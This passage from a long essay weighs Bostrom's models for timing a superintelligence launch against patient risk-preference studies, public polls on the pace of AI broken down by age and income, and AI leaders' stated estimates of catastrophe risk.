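Two patient studies give some support to the second possibility. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* surveyed people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, about a treatment that reprograms the patient's own immune cells. Younger patients with a college degree were more likely to accept risk in exchange for benefit. Older patients without a degree were more likely to choose the option with the lowest risk of dying from treatment. The study grouped patients by age and education together, so it can't isolate the effect of age.

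Even the patients who would risk death for more time before relapse were cautious. They would accept at most an 8 percent risk of dying from the treatment to extend that time from three years to five, with only minor limits on daily life. If only relapse-free years counted, the break-even risk would be 1 − 3/5, or 40 percent. Patients also value life after a relapse, but if they expected five such years either way, the break-even risk would still be 1 − 8/10, or 20 percent.

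*Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* covered 307 people in China, Taiwan and South Korea with an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Patients aged 56 and over placed more value on cutting their risk of death over the next three years than younger patients did, while those who also had other illnesses placed less value on it. The effect of illness matches what the models predict, but the effect of age is the reverse. It therefore seems unwise to treat the old and the sick as a single group with the same appetite for risk, though 56 is far below 80 and neither study offered rejuvenation.

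### Wanting to live much longer

None of these patients could gain centuries of extra life. Surveys about radically longer lives do offer that gain, but usually without any risk.

People's enthusiasm for living longer depends heavily on whether they expect to stay healthy. The blog post *How Do People Feel about Life Extension?* (2010) summarises a survey about a pill that would slow ageing and let people live to 150. About 80 percent of participants could name at least one personal downside, and the most common worry was extra years of bad health. In a University of Queensland study of 605 Australians aged 18 to 96, described in Medical Xpress' *Study reveals people's thoughts on living longer* (2009), people said they would spend the added time with their families.

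The LessWrong post *my hobby running deranged surveys* reports a poll its author commissioned on whether Americans would choose to live forever "in perfect health and youth" if they could change their minds later. Two-thirds said yes, 14 percent said no and the rest were unsure. Telling respondents to assume that overpopulation and inequality were no longer problems barely changed the result. A commenter compared three earlier surveys on the subject. Support was lowest in one by the Pew Research Center, which asked about living to 120, and highest in one that guaranteed physical and mental health.

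The poll is weak evidence against what Haggstrom and the commenter on Bostrom's paper expected, that most people would find such a life unappealing. It is weak because the samples were of a few hundred people who answer online questions for small rewards, and because the author couldn't name the pollster under the terms of service. The author also published no breakdown by age, so the poll can't show whether 80-year-olds want endless youth more than 25-year-olds do.

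People may also want a long life for themselves without wanting society to pursue it. Only 35 percent thought that technology for greatly extending healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, and the same share thought it should not. In the same series of polls, 6 percent thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea and 75 percent thought it would be a bad one. Most respondents apparently want the longer life that Bostrom thinks superintelligence could bring, but don't want superintelligence to be built. No question linked the two, though, and some people may never have considered that superintelligence could cure ageing.

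### As safe as flying

University of Queensland researchers came closer to asking about the trade itself in a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 percent of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying kills about 150 people a year, and the risk of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Noetel puts the risk from AI at 4,000 times that level using skilled forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times using AI experts' estimates. He compares the lower figure to five large airliners crashing every day.

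Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 expected deaths a year, enough to fill about five Dreamliners a day. Noetel gives forecasts of a 2 to 12 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100. If a catastrophe were certain to kill everyone, even a 2 percent chance would mean more than 2 million expected deaths a year, so the 600,000 figure must be based on the assumption that many catastrophes would spare most of humanity.

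Airline deaths are recorded, while the AI figure comes from people's judgment about something that has never happened. Estimates vary enormously depending on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the views of 272 experts, attributes part of their disagreement to the lack of a historical record to calibrate against.

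The wording of such surveys may also push estimates up. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the researcher survey because he thought many questions took existential risk for granted. His objection is a reason to doubt any precise multiple such as 4,000, but AI would still miss the airline standard even if its risk were a thousand times lower than the forecasters estimated.

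A greater difficulty is that no test or forecast could show that superintelligence met the standard, because the permitted risk is so small. For the expected toll from extinction to be no more than 150 deaths a year, the annual chance of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 55 million. It is hard to believe that 94 percent of Australians have such a limit in mind. Most probably meant that AI should be very safe, and aviation is a familiar example of that.

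The nuclear industry's limits would give a less dramatic result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable above 10 in 100,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Spread over the world's population, 600,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 7 in 100,000 for each person, which is just within the upper limit but about 70 times the broadly acceptable level. The AI experts' estimate would be more than five times the upper limit. These limits apply to one person's risk and don't account for the possibility that everybody dies in the same accident.

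The aviation comparison also leaves out benefits. The 600,000 expected deaths are about 1 percent of the 62 million deaths from ordinary causes each year. AI that prevented 1 percent of these ordinary deaths would save about as many people as it was expected to kill, although a catastrophe would kill younger people on average. Airline passengers accept a small risk to reach their destination, and they might accept a larger one if they were flying to get a cure.

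### One percent for twenty more years

In SARA's question with benefits, half of the respondents would refuse even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. In the now-or-never model, the 20 extra years alone justify a 27 percent risk for a 25-year-old and a 69 percent risk for an 80-year-old. A 3 percent discount rate lowers these figures to about 10 and 59 percent, so impatience can't explain why half the respondents refused a 1 percent risk.

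Some people probably refused because they dislike trading life for anything. A quarter of the sickle cell patients and caregivers would accept no risk of death or graft-versus-host disease for a cure, and over a third of the hospital patients would not give up any time for excellent health. But the share refusing is larger here, even though the benefits offered include two decades of life and a stable climate. People may consider a shared catastrophe much worse than their own death, as the economic models allow. They may also have doubted the benefits, or objected to anyone taking such a risk on other people's behalf.

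The other half would accept a risk of at least 1 percent, but the published summary doesn't show how much risk they would accept. If many would accept 20 percent, the average accepted risk could be quite high. Similarly, the median among people with HIV was 10 percent, but a quarter would accept 50 percent.

Noetel reports that 80 percent of Australians in the SARA survey would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. By the rule of sixteen months per percentage point, which counts only people now alive, that cut justifies about six years of delay. Most respondents therefore favour a longer wait than Bostrom's person-affecting standard supports. This could be because they care about humanity's survival as well as their own, or because nobody reminded them that advanced AI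 might have saved some of the people who would die during the delay.

SARA's question about 20 extra years may be the closest a sizeable public survey has come to asking whether people would risk human extinction for longer, healthier lives. Researchers could test this more directly by asking people whether they would accept a stated chance of extinction for a stated chance of rejuvenation, telling them when treatments would arrive, and comparing the answers of the young, the old and the seriously ill. They could also ask the same people about an operation with the same odds that put only their own life at risk, to separate fear of their own death from fear of everyone dying.

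### A patient can refuse

If someone would take a 10 percent risk of death to be cured of HIV, we still don't know whether they would expose their children to that risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists the consent of those affected among the grounds for accepting a risk. A patient consents by agreeing to the treatment, but people who refused a launch of superintelligence would face its risk anyway.

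Medicine does allow some people to choose for others, as when parents agree to a transplant for a sick child. The child is the one who stands to be cured, and the parents usually know the child well. But even close relatives can misjudge what a patient wants. Tsevat and colleagues also questioned the people who would make decisions for their elderly patients if necessary, mostly spouses and adult children. On average, they overestimated how much time the patients would give up for better health, and one in five overestimated it by at least three months out of twelve. The researchers recommended asking the patients.

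## What polls say about the pace of AI, overall and by age

Pollsters have asked Americans about the pace of AI many times since 2025, and far more people have wanted it slower than faster. If the timing models are right, support for speed should rise with age, making old people the exception. Support rises with age in some polls and falls in others. Even in the poll that fits the prediction best, most people over 65 want caution.

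### Too fast, by a wide margin

Some pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast. YouGov does this in its polls for The Economist, as did the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, whose results appear in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Others ask people to choose between policies. The Harris Poll did this for Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), as did the pollsters for Fox News whose work is described in Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four policies.

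| Poll | Date and people asked | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, with Harris | May 2025, Americans | Get AI right first time though breakthroughs come later, or go quickly for earlier breakthroughs and accept mistakes | 77% slower, 23% quicker |
| Balara, for Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Go carefully to manage risks to the US, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
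| YouGov, for The Economist | 29 May–1 June 2026, US adults | Too quickly, about right or too slowly | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Four options, including stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

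Hardly anyone says that AI is moving too slowly. More people favor speed in the Harris and Fox polls, probably because people who are content with the present pace had to pick a side. The Harris wording also makes caution easy to choose, since few people will say they want companies to make mistakes. But the majorities in the YouGov and AP-NORC polls are almost as large, and those questions mention neither risks nor benefits. In an earlier YouGov poll from May 2026, which asked a slightly different question, 71 percent said AI was moving too fast.

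In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov found a smaller gap between the parties, of 71 to 66 percent.

These are all polls of Americans. Australians in the SARA survey were at least as cautious, and most supported a ten-year delay to make advanced AI safer.

### Slower does not mean never

People who want AI to slow down don't necessarily want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) drew that distinction in the headline of its September poll, and it made a large difference in a wording experiment by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation. In June 2026 the institute offered 1,007 likely voters three policies, two at a time. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78 percent preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, which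 8 percent chose. Standards also beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66 percent to 21, but the ban beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17.

Support for the same ban was three times as high when the only alternative was no regulation. The ban would have lasted only until research proved the more powerful systems safe. A headline saying that most voters want to ban more powerful AI would be accurate for one question but badly misleading for the other.

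The descriptions may have raised support for the standards. Voters read that standards would keep AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, whereas without regulation users would bear all the responsibility for illegal acts. Still, when the institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent, a majority every time. Quinnipiac, which has no comparable stake, found 86 percent in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

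Few polls ask specifically about superintelligence. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause on advanced AI, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults that asked about "superhuman AI", its term for superintelligence. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent thought nobody should ever build it, or that nobody should build it until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible.

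The full results in Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) show that 30 percent of respondents would never allow superhuman AI, and about a third would accept it if it were safe. The introduction that respondents read mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, which is more balanced than one might expect from a campaigning group. But they also read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow human-level AI within weeks or months, which may have made some of them more nervous.

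Most people who want to wait don't seem to think that disaster is certain. YouGov asked people whether they agreed with Yudkowsky's claim, without naming him, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence. 22 percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A person can doubt that disaster is certain and still worry that it is possible, which is a good reason to want more safety work first.

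### Cures are a good reason, but not enough

The YouGov and AP-NORC questions on pace don't mention cures or longer life. Harris's wording included "breakthroughs", which could mean a cancer drug or a better phone. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, 35.6 percent agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits, but that question was about AI in general.

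When the Future of Life Institute asked about cures, 83 percent of respondents said curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI at the level of human experts, and 8 percent said it was a bad one. For superhuman AI, 58 percent said "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason and 22 percent said it was a bad one. The second question involved both a more powerful AI and a more ambitious goal, so it's hard to tell which lowered support. The goal may be part of the explanation, because 67 percent thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build the same superhuman AI.

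58 percent see an end to ageing as a good reason for superhuman AI, and 64 percent want nobody to build it until it is safe, or ever, so at least 22 percent must hold both opinions. A person can consistently want the cures and still prefer to wait for a safer launch, which is often the best choice in Bostrom's own models. The poll doesn't show how long these people would wait or how much remaining risk they would then accept.

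People may also not have medical benefits in mind when they think about AI in general. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026), from a group that campaigns for medical research, describes public opinion as leaning towards seeing AI as a risk rather than a benefit. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), raised two topics that have little to do with living longer. He said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned the *Terminator* films.

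### Does support for speed rise with age?

In Fox's December poll, as the models predict, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a slower pace, though majorities of both groups did. The AP-NORC poll may also fit the prediction. Fortune, which carried the Associated Press's story about the poll, reported that people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or over. This comparison comes just after the party figures on pace, so the concern may be about pace.

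In the Harris poll, by contrast, 91 percent of baby boomers (then about 60 to 80) supported slower development, compared with 74 percent of Generation Z, the youngest adults, and 63 percent of millennials (roughly 30 to 45). In YouGov's poll, 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults.

A later Fox poll contradicted Fox's earlier result. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll that asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. Among voters over 65, 88 percent chose protection, compared with 66 percent of those under 30. The older group was also more likely to call regulation urgent, by 84 percent to 69 percent.

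The same two firms ran both Fox polls, with the same mix of phone calls and text messages, so the questions most likely caused the reversal. The December poll described the fast option as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, which old people care about much more than young people do. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 56 percent of people over 65 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. So the older voters who chose speed in December may have been thinking about China, and the poll is poor evidence that they wanted cures sooner.

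Views on AI regulation vary little with age in one University of Pennsylvania poll question. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the university's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each. In the summer, 74 percent of people under 30 and 70 percent of those over 65 said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Young adults have soured on AI

Views on AI's harm are easier to measure than views on its pace, and young adults' views on harm have changed quickly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47 percent of people aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, compared with 39 percent of all adults. Among young adults, the share was 36 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in 2024. The share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 percent in a year.

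Annenberg's surveys also found more pessimism among the young. In the summer of 2026, 47 percent of the youngest adults expected AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years, compared with 30 percent of people over 65. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, found that concern about AI hardly varied between generations, and the AI Policy Institute found old people far more worried than young people.

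| Poll | Question | Youngest group | Groups between | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, with Harris | Prefer slower AI | 74% (Gen Z) | 63%, 77% | 91% (boomers) |
| YouGov | Pace is about right | 28% (under 45) | – | 18% (45 and over) |
| Balara, for Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 66% (under 30) | not reported | 88% (65 and over) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% (18–29) | 64%, 67% | 70% (65 and over) |
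| AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited | 41% (18–34) | 50%, 53% | 73% (65 and over) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 78% (Gen Z) | 81%, 79%, 82% | 72% (born 1928–1945) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will be bad for the US | 47% (18–29) | 42%, 40% | 30% (65 and over) |

Only the first two rows of the table are about pace, and people's opinions about harm don't reliably show what they think about pace. In YouGov's poll, most adults under 45 said AI was advancing too quickly, even though more of them expected it to have a good effect on their own lives than a bad one (45 percent to 32). Among people aged 45 and over, more expected a bad effect than a good one (38 percent to 31).

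The timing models also concern the risk of dying, either in a catastrophe or before the cures arrive. A 22-year-old who thinks AI is ruining the job market may be right, but that is a different kind of harm.

### Volunteers and random samples

Polls may disagree about which age group is more wary of AI largely because pollsters find their respondents in different ways. Harris, YouGov and the AI Policy Institute use online panels of volunteers, who usually get small rewards. AP-NORC, Annenberg, Gallup, Pew, Quinnipiac and Fox start from random samples of households, phone numbers or registered voters. Older people look more wary than young people in the volunteer polls, but in the random samples the young usually look more wary or there is little difference.

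Two polls with almost the same question had the same result for older adults but different results for the youngest. CBS News (2026) had YouGov ask 2,064 adults in May whether AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs, and Quinnipiac had asked its random sample in March. In both polls, 66 percent of the older group (people over 65 for CBS, baby boomers for Quinnipiac) expected fewer jobs. Among the youngest adults, 57 percent expected fewer jobs in the CBS poll, compared with 81 percent in Quinnipiac's. The share of the youngest adults who expected AI to create jobs overall was 21 percent in the CBS poll and 4 percent in Quinnipiac's.

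Polls on data centres also differed on which age group was more opposed. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 50 percent of people under 30 opposed building one in their area, compared with 62 percent of older adults. A few weeks later, Annenberg found that 70 percent of people under 30 were opposed, compared with 57 percent of those over 65.

One possible reason is that some people click through online surveys carelessly to collect the reward. If more of them are young, or say they are, young people will look less worried than they are. Careless answers to a yes-or-no question pull the result towards an even split. CBS asked four such questions about what AI companies are trying to do, and people under 30 were closer to an even split than people over 65 on three of them, including both unflattering ones. The two groups gave the same answer on the fourth. But genuine uncertainty among young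 people would produce the same pattern.

But random samples include few young people. Annenberg's summer survey had 213 respondents under 30, so any percentage for that group could be off by almost nine points in either direction. Fox's May poll doesn't fit the pattern, because it used a random sample of voters and still found older voters more cautious.

The Harris and YouGov results are therefore weaker evidence against the models than they first seem. The two random-sample polls that suggest an age difference on pace itself, Fox's in December and AP-NORC's in September, both point to more caution among the young, as the models predict. But Balara's article on the Fox poll and Fortune's on the AP-NORC poll give no percentages by age, and Fox's question also mentioned China. It's safest to conclude that the direction of the age difference is uncertain and that the difference is much smaller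 than the models imply. The earlier figures imply that nearly everyone past their mid-seventies should want superintelligence immediately, and none of these polls shows anything like that.

### Why most old people don't want to hurry

Older people expect more from AI in medicine than young people do, so doubt about the benefits may not explain the age gap in views on AI's pace. In Annenberg's spring survey, 63 percent of people over 65 thought AI would have a good effect on medical research over the next ten years, compared with 43 percent of those under 30. In a CBS poll, 79 percent of the older group and 65 percent of the younger said AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

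Older people seem to believe that the technology is coming. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 70 percent of people aged 55 and over expected someone to develop superhuman AI, a slightly higher share than among younger adults. Only 14 percent of the older group thought that technical limits or governments would prevent it, compared with 28 percent of younger adults.

Better medical research is still a long way from rejuvenation. Someone aged 80, with about nine years left to live, could expect AI to produce excellent cancer drugs in the 2040s and still not expect to benefit. That kind of doubt seems to me the most natural explanation for old people's caution, but these polls can't confirm it because the pollsters didn't ask people whether they expected to live to see ageing cured.

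Familiarity with AI explains part of the pattern. CBS News (2026), an article on the CBS poll, suggests it as a reason why the young people polled were less worried about jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 9 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be good for the country, compared with 29 percent of frequent users. The most frequent users were aged 30 to 49, roughly the generation that was least keen on slowing AI down in the Harris poll. But people under 30 in the Annenberg survey were much gloomier about AI than people over 65, even though they used it more. People who already like AI presumably also use it more, which would account for some of the difference between users and non-users.

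The Future of Life Institute also tested its respondents' knowledge of what current AI systems can do, which is different from how much they use AI. Among the highest scorers, 79 percent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the lowest scorers. Almost half of the high scorers were 55 or over. Support for unrestricted development was highest among people who worked in AI or rated their own knowledge as advanced. It was 39 percent among both low scorers and daily users.

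**Fear for jobs** should make old people less cautious, because most of them have retired. Only 8 percent of people over 65 told Annenberg they were worried about losing their job or some hours to AI, compared with 29 percent of people under 30 and 44 percent of those aged 30 to 49. Job fears can't explain why older people would want AI to slow down, but they may well explain why young people have become so negative. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in a year. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 think they or someone they know has lost a job to AI, though the true share is probably lower.

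This makes it harder to test the timing models with polls. If a future poll finds old people keener on fast AI than young people, it may only mean that old people no longer have jobs to lose. The poll would have to ask about superintelligence and catastrophe separately from work.

Concern for grandchildren is a plausible reason for caution and would fit the 91 percent of boomers who chose caution in the Harris poll, but there is little evidence for it. Balara reported in December that mothers were more likely than fathers to want a slower pace. Women in general were more cautious than men, though, so this is weak evidence that having children matters. A pollster could test the grandchildren explanation by comparing old people who have grandchildren with those who don't.

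Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match their self-interest. Someone asked what AI companies should do may answer as a citizen, based on what seems right or good for the country, without considering their own life expectancy. They may also not be thinking about superintelligence. When YouGov asked how well AI reasons, 47 percent of people aged 45 and over said worse than humans, and 31 percent said as well or better. People who think AI reasons worse than humans are unlikely to be considering whether it will cure ageing in their lifetime.

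The warning means that polls can't refute the models, because the models describe what would be best for a person under certain assumptions, and people may not want what is best for them. But it also means that old people's interests, as the models calculate them, don't prove that old people support a faster launch. Most old people who have given pollsters an opinion don't support one.

### The poor and the sick

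The models also predict that people with harder lives should be in more of a hurry for AI. Quinnipiac's March poll gives some indication of how views differ by income. Only 34 percent of people in households earning less than $50,000 a year thought AI would do more good than harm in health care, compared with 66 percent in households earning more than $200,000. For day-to-day life, the figures were 26 and 52 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) had already described a similar divide, with poorer Americans tending to see AI as a threat and richer ones as a benefit.

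These questions are about benefit, not pace, but the answers suggest that poor people don't expect much of a share in the gains. If they are right, they have less reason to hurry than Bostrom supposes. A faster launch might help them more than they expect, but they would have to accept that claim from people they have little reason to trust.

Neither Annenberg nor Quinnipiac separates the seriously ill from the healthy. Annenberg divides its results by party, AI use and age, and Quinnipiac mainly by party, education, sex, generation and income. Age is a poor stand-in for illness, because many 70-year-olds are well and some 30-year-olds are dying. A patient with six months to live might feel very differently about the pace of AI from a healthy person of the same age, but an ordinary sample of a thousand includes too few such patients to affect the result.

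Quinnipiac also asked in March whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. Five percent of Americans said yes, 47 percent said no, and 46 percent said they didn't know enough to tell. In the oldest group, people aged about 80 and over, 2 percent said yes and 76 percent didn't know. According to the timing models, this group has the most to gain from faster AI development.

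## Who the decision-makers are, and what risks they say they accept

The heads of the leading AI laboratories are mostly in their forties and fifties, very rich, and not publicly known to be seriously ill. According to the timing models, people like that should want to wait, though some of the largest investors are old enough to want AI sooner.

### Ages and fortunes

The world's median age is a little over 30, according to United Nations figures that Bostrom cites, so all the laboratory heads are older than at least half of humanity. The median American adult is in their late forties, so the heads are about average or slightly young by that measure. The last column of this table applies the earlier timing rule to an average American of each head's age, assuming a 20 percent catastrophe risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

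| Person | Role | Born | Age at end of 2026 | Best delay at that age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | 1985 | 41 | about 13 years |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Head of Meta | 1984 | 42 | about 13 years |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 1983 | 43 | about 13 years |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder of Google DeepMind | 1976 | 50 | about 10 years |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | 1971 | 55 | about 7 years |
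| Marc Andreessen | Venture capitalist | 1971 | 55 | about 7 years |
| Jensen Huang | Head of Nvidia, which makes AI chips | 1963 | 63 | about 4 years |
| Masayoshi Son | Head of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | 1957 | 69 | about 2 years |
| Larry Ellison | Co-founder of Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI | 1944 | 82 | none |

These delays ignore everything particular about the people named. Rich people tend to live longer than average, which would lengthen the delays somewhat.

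Senior staff can be even younger. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was born in the late 1980s, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, in 1991. The politicians with the most power over AI are much older. Donald Trump turned 80 in 2026 and Xi Jinping turned 73.

Much of the money in AI comes from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, whose shareholders include pension funds with members of every age. An investor's age therefore matters mainly where one person has a lot of control, as Son does at SoftBank.

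### Why would comfortable people hurry?

Bostrom worried that comfortable and secure people might postpone the launch forever, especially if a single company or an international body controlled the timing.

Until recently, the heads of the laboratories were competing to build superintelligence first, even though they were rich enough to gain little from more consumption and young enough to wait. Age and health can't explain that. Age could explain why an 82-year-old investor would be in a hurry, but the fact that someone's age fits a model is poor evidence of what that person wants.

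Beliefs about AI or concern for other people might explain it instead. Private motives may matter too, but outsiders can't measure them. Altman has invested in a longevity company, and Haggstrom thinks glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does. Economists have also suggested that leaders are unusually willing to gamble, though that is a modelling assumption. The leaders' public statements are better evidence.

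### The risks they have named

Musk has given the most figures. In July 2026, the editor of The Economist asked him whether he still put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and he did not dispute the figure. According to 赵's Chinese report on the interview, *马斯克最新访谈*, the editor also asked whether he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20 percent chance of exploding and killing him. He said he would, and that all anyone can do is make a bad outcome less likely.

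That is the closest any of these leaders has come to naming a risk they would accept. But unlike AI, a rocket endangers only the people who choose to board it, and the question didn't offer the option of waiting for a safer one. In the timing model, a 20 percent risk justifies waiting about seven years for an average 55-year-old, and even a 10 percent risk justifies waiting three or four.

In September, Senator Ted Cruz said that Musk had given him the same range (TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026)). Later that month, Musk told a Chinese broadcaster that the chance of a good outcome was about 90 percent and of a bad one 10 percent, according to the Russian report *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (Life.ru, 2026). Ten percent is the bottom of his earlier range, but a bad outcome could be much milder than extinction, so he may not have changed his mind.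 In December he said that some risk of extinction always remains, whether from a natural disaster, a world war or AI (Ведомости's *Маск* (2026)). Asked about the threat from AI at a conference in September, he had joked that we are all going to die anyway, which is Bostrom's central point (TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026)).

Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which also covers more than extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) has since rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

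He is right that the risk isn't fixed, and Bostrom assumes the same in his timing models. But people who have to live with the result still need to know how large the risk will be when a company launches. They can't tell from a promise to stop if safety proves impossible whether Anthropic would go ahead at a 1 percent risk or a 10 percent risk. Scott Aaronson gives a limit of 2 percent, which others can at least dispute.

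Altman and Hassabis have mostly avoided putting a number on the risk. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (quoted in Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Hassabis said in 2025 that the risk was definitely above zero and probably not negligible.

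In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). They also warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Anyone who holds that view should see danger in some launches that Bostrom's models count as complete successes. But in committing never to surrender control, they did not specify how small the probability of losing it must be.

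Andreessen is the exception, because he doesn't believe there is a high risk of catastrophe to accept. In a 2023 essay, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error".

Some people suspect that the companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Quartz described one of Amodei's essays as partly a "positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the only company voicing concern. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger rejected the suspicion of a publicity stunt, pointing out that people in the field had these worries decades before the companies existed. Altman's 2015 warning also came before OpenAI was founded.

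If Musk sincerely believes the risk is 10 to 20 percent, his estimate is well above the 5 percent median that AI researchers gave in 2023. The gap with the public is larger, since half of the Australians in the SARA survey would refuse even a 1 percent risk in exchange for large benefits.

### Cures

The leaders' most common moral reason for continuing to develop AI, like Bostrom's, is that it could save and extend lives. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade, which he thought might eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan to about 150. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. Andreessen made the strongest claim. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented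 "a form of murder".

Amodei has personal reasons to feel strongly about medical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He still expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

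Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan is far shorter than Bostrom's 1,400 years, but it would still justify taking a large risk if the only alternative were never to build superintelligence. An average 43-year-old American has about 37 years left. Living to 150 would raise that to 107, so the break-even risk would be 65 percent, or 30 percent with a 3 percent discount rate. Amodei doesn't make this argument, and he writes much more about patients in general than about himself.

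Healthy, secure people might want to hurry so that cures reach people who are ill. But the hope of cures doesn't justify much haste at the risks Musk names. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and safety work removes 10 percent of that risk each year, the best delay for everyone now alive is around ten years, using real death rates. If safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, an immediate launch is better, because waiting lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points a year while the loss from ordinary deaths is about 0.6 points. Anyone who wants to hurry to save lives therefore needs to believe either that the danger is small or that waiting would do little to reduce it.

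Andreessen believes the danger is small, so his conclusion follows from his beliefs. They don't justify calling a delay "murder", though, because he counts only the people who die during the delay and none of those whom a safer launch would save.

### Rivals

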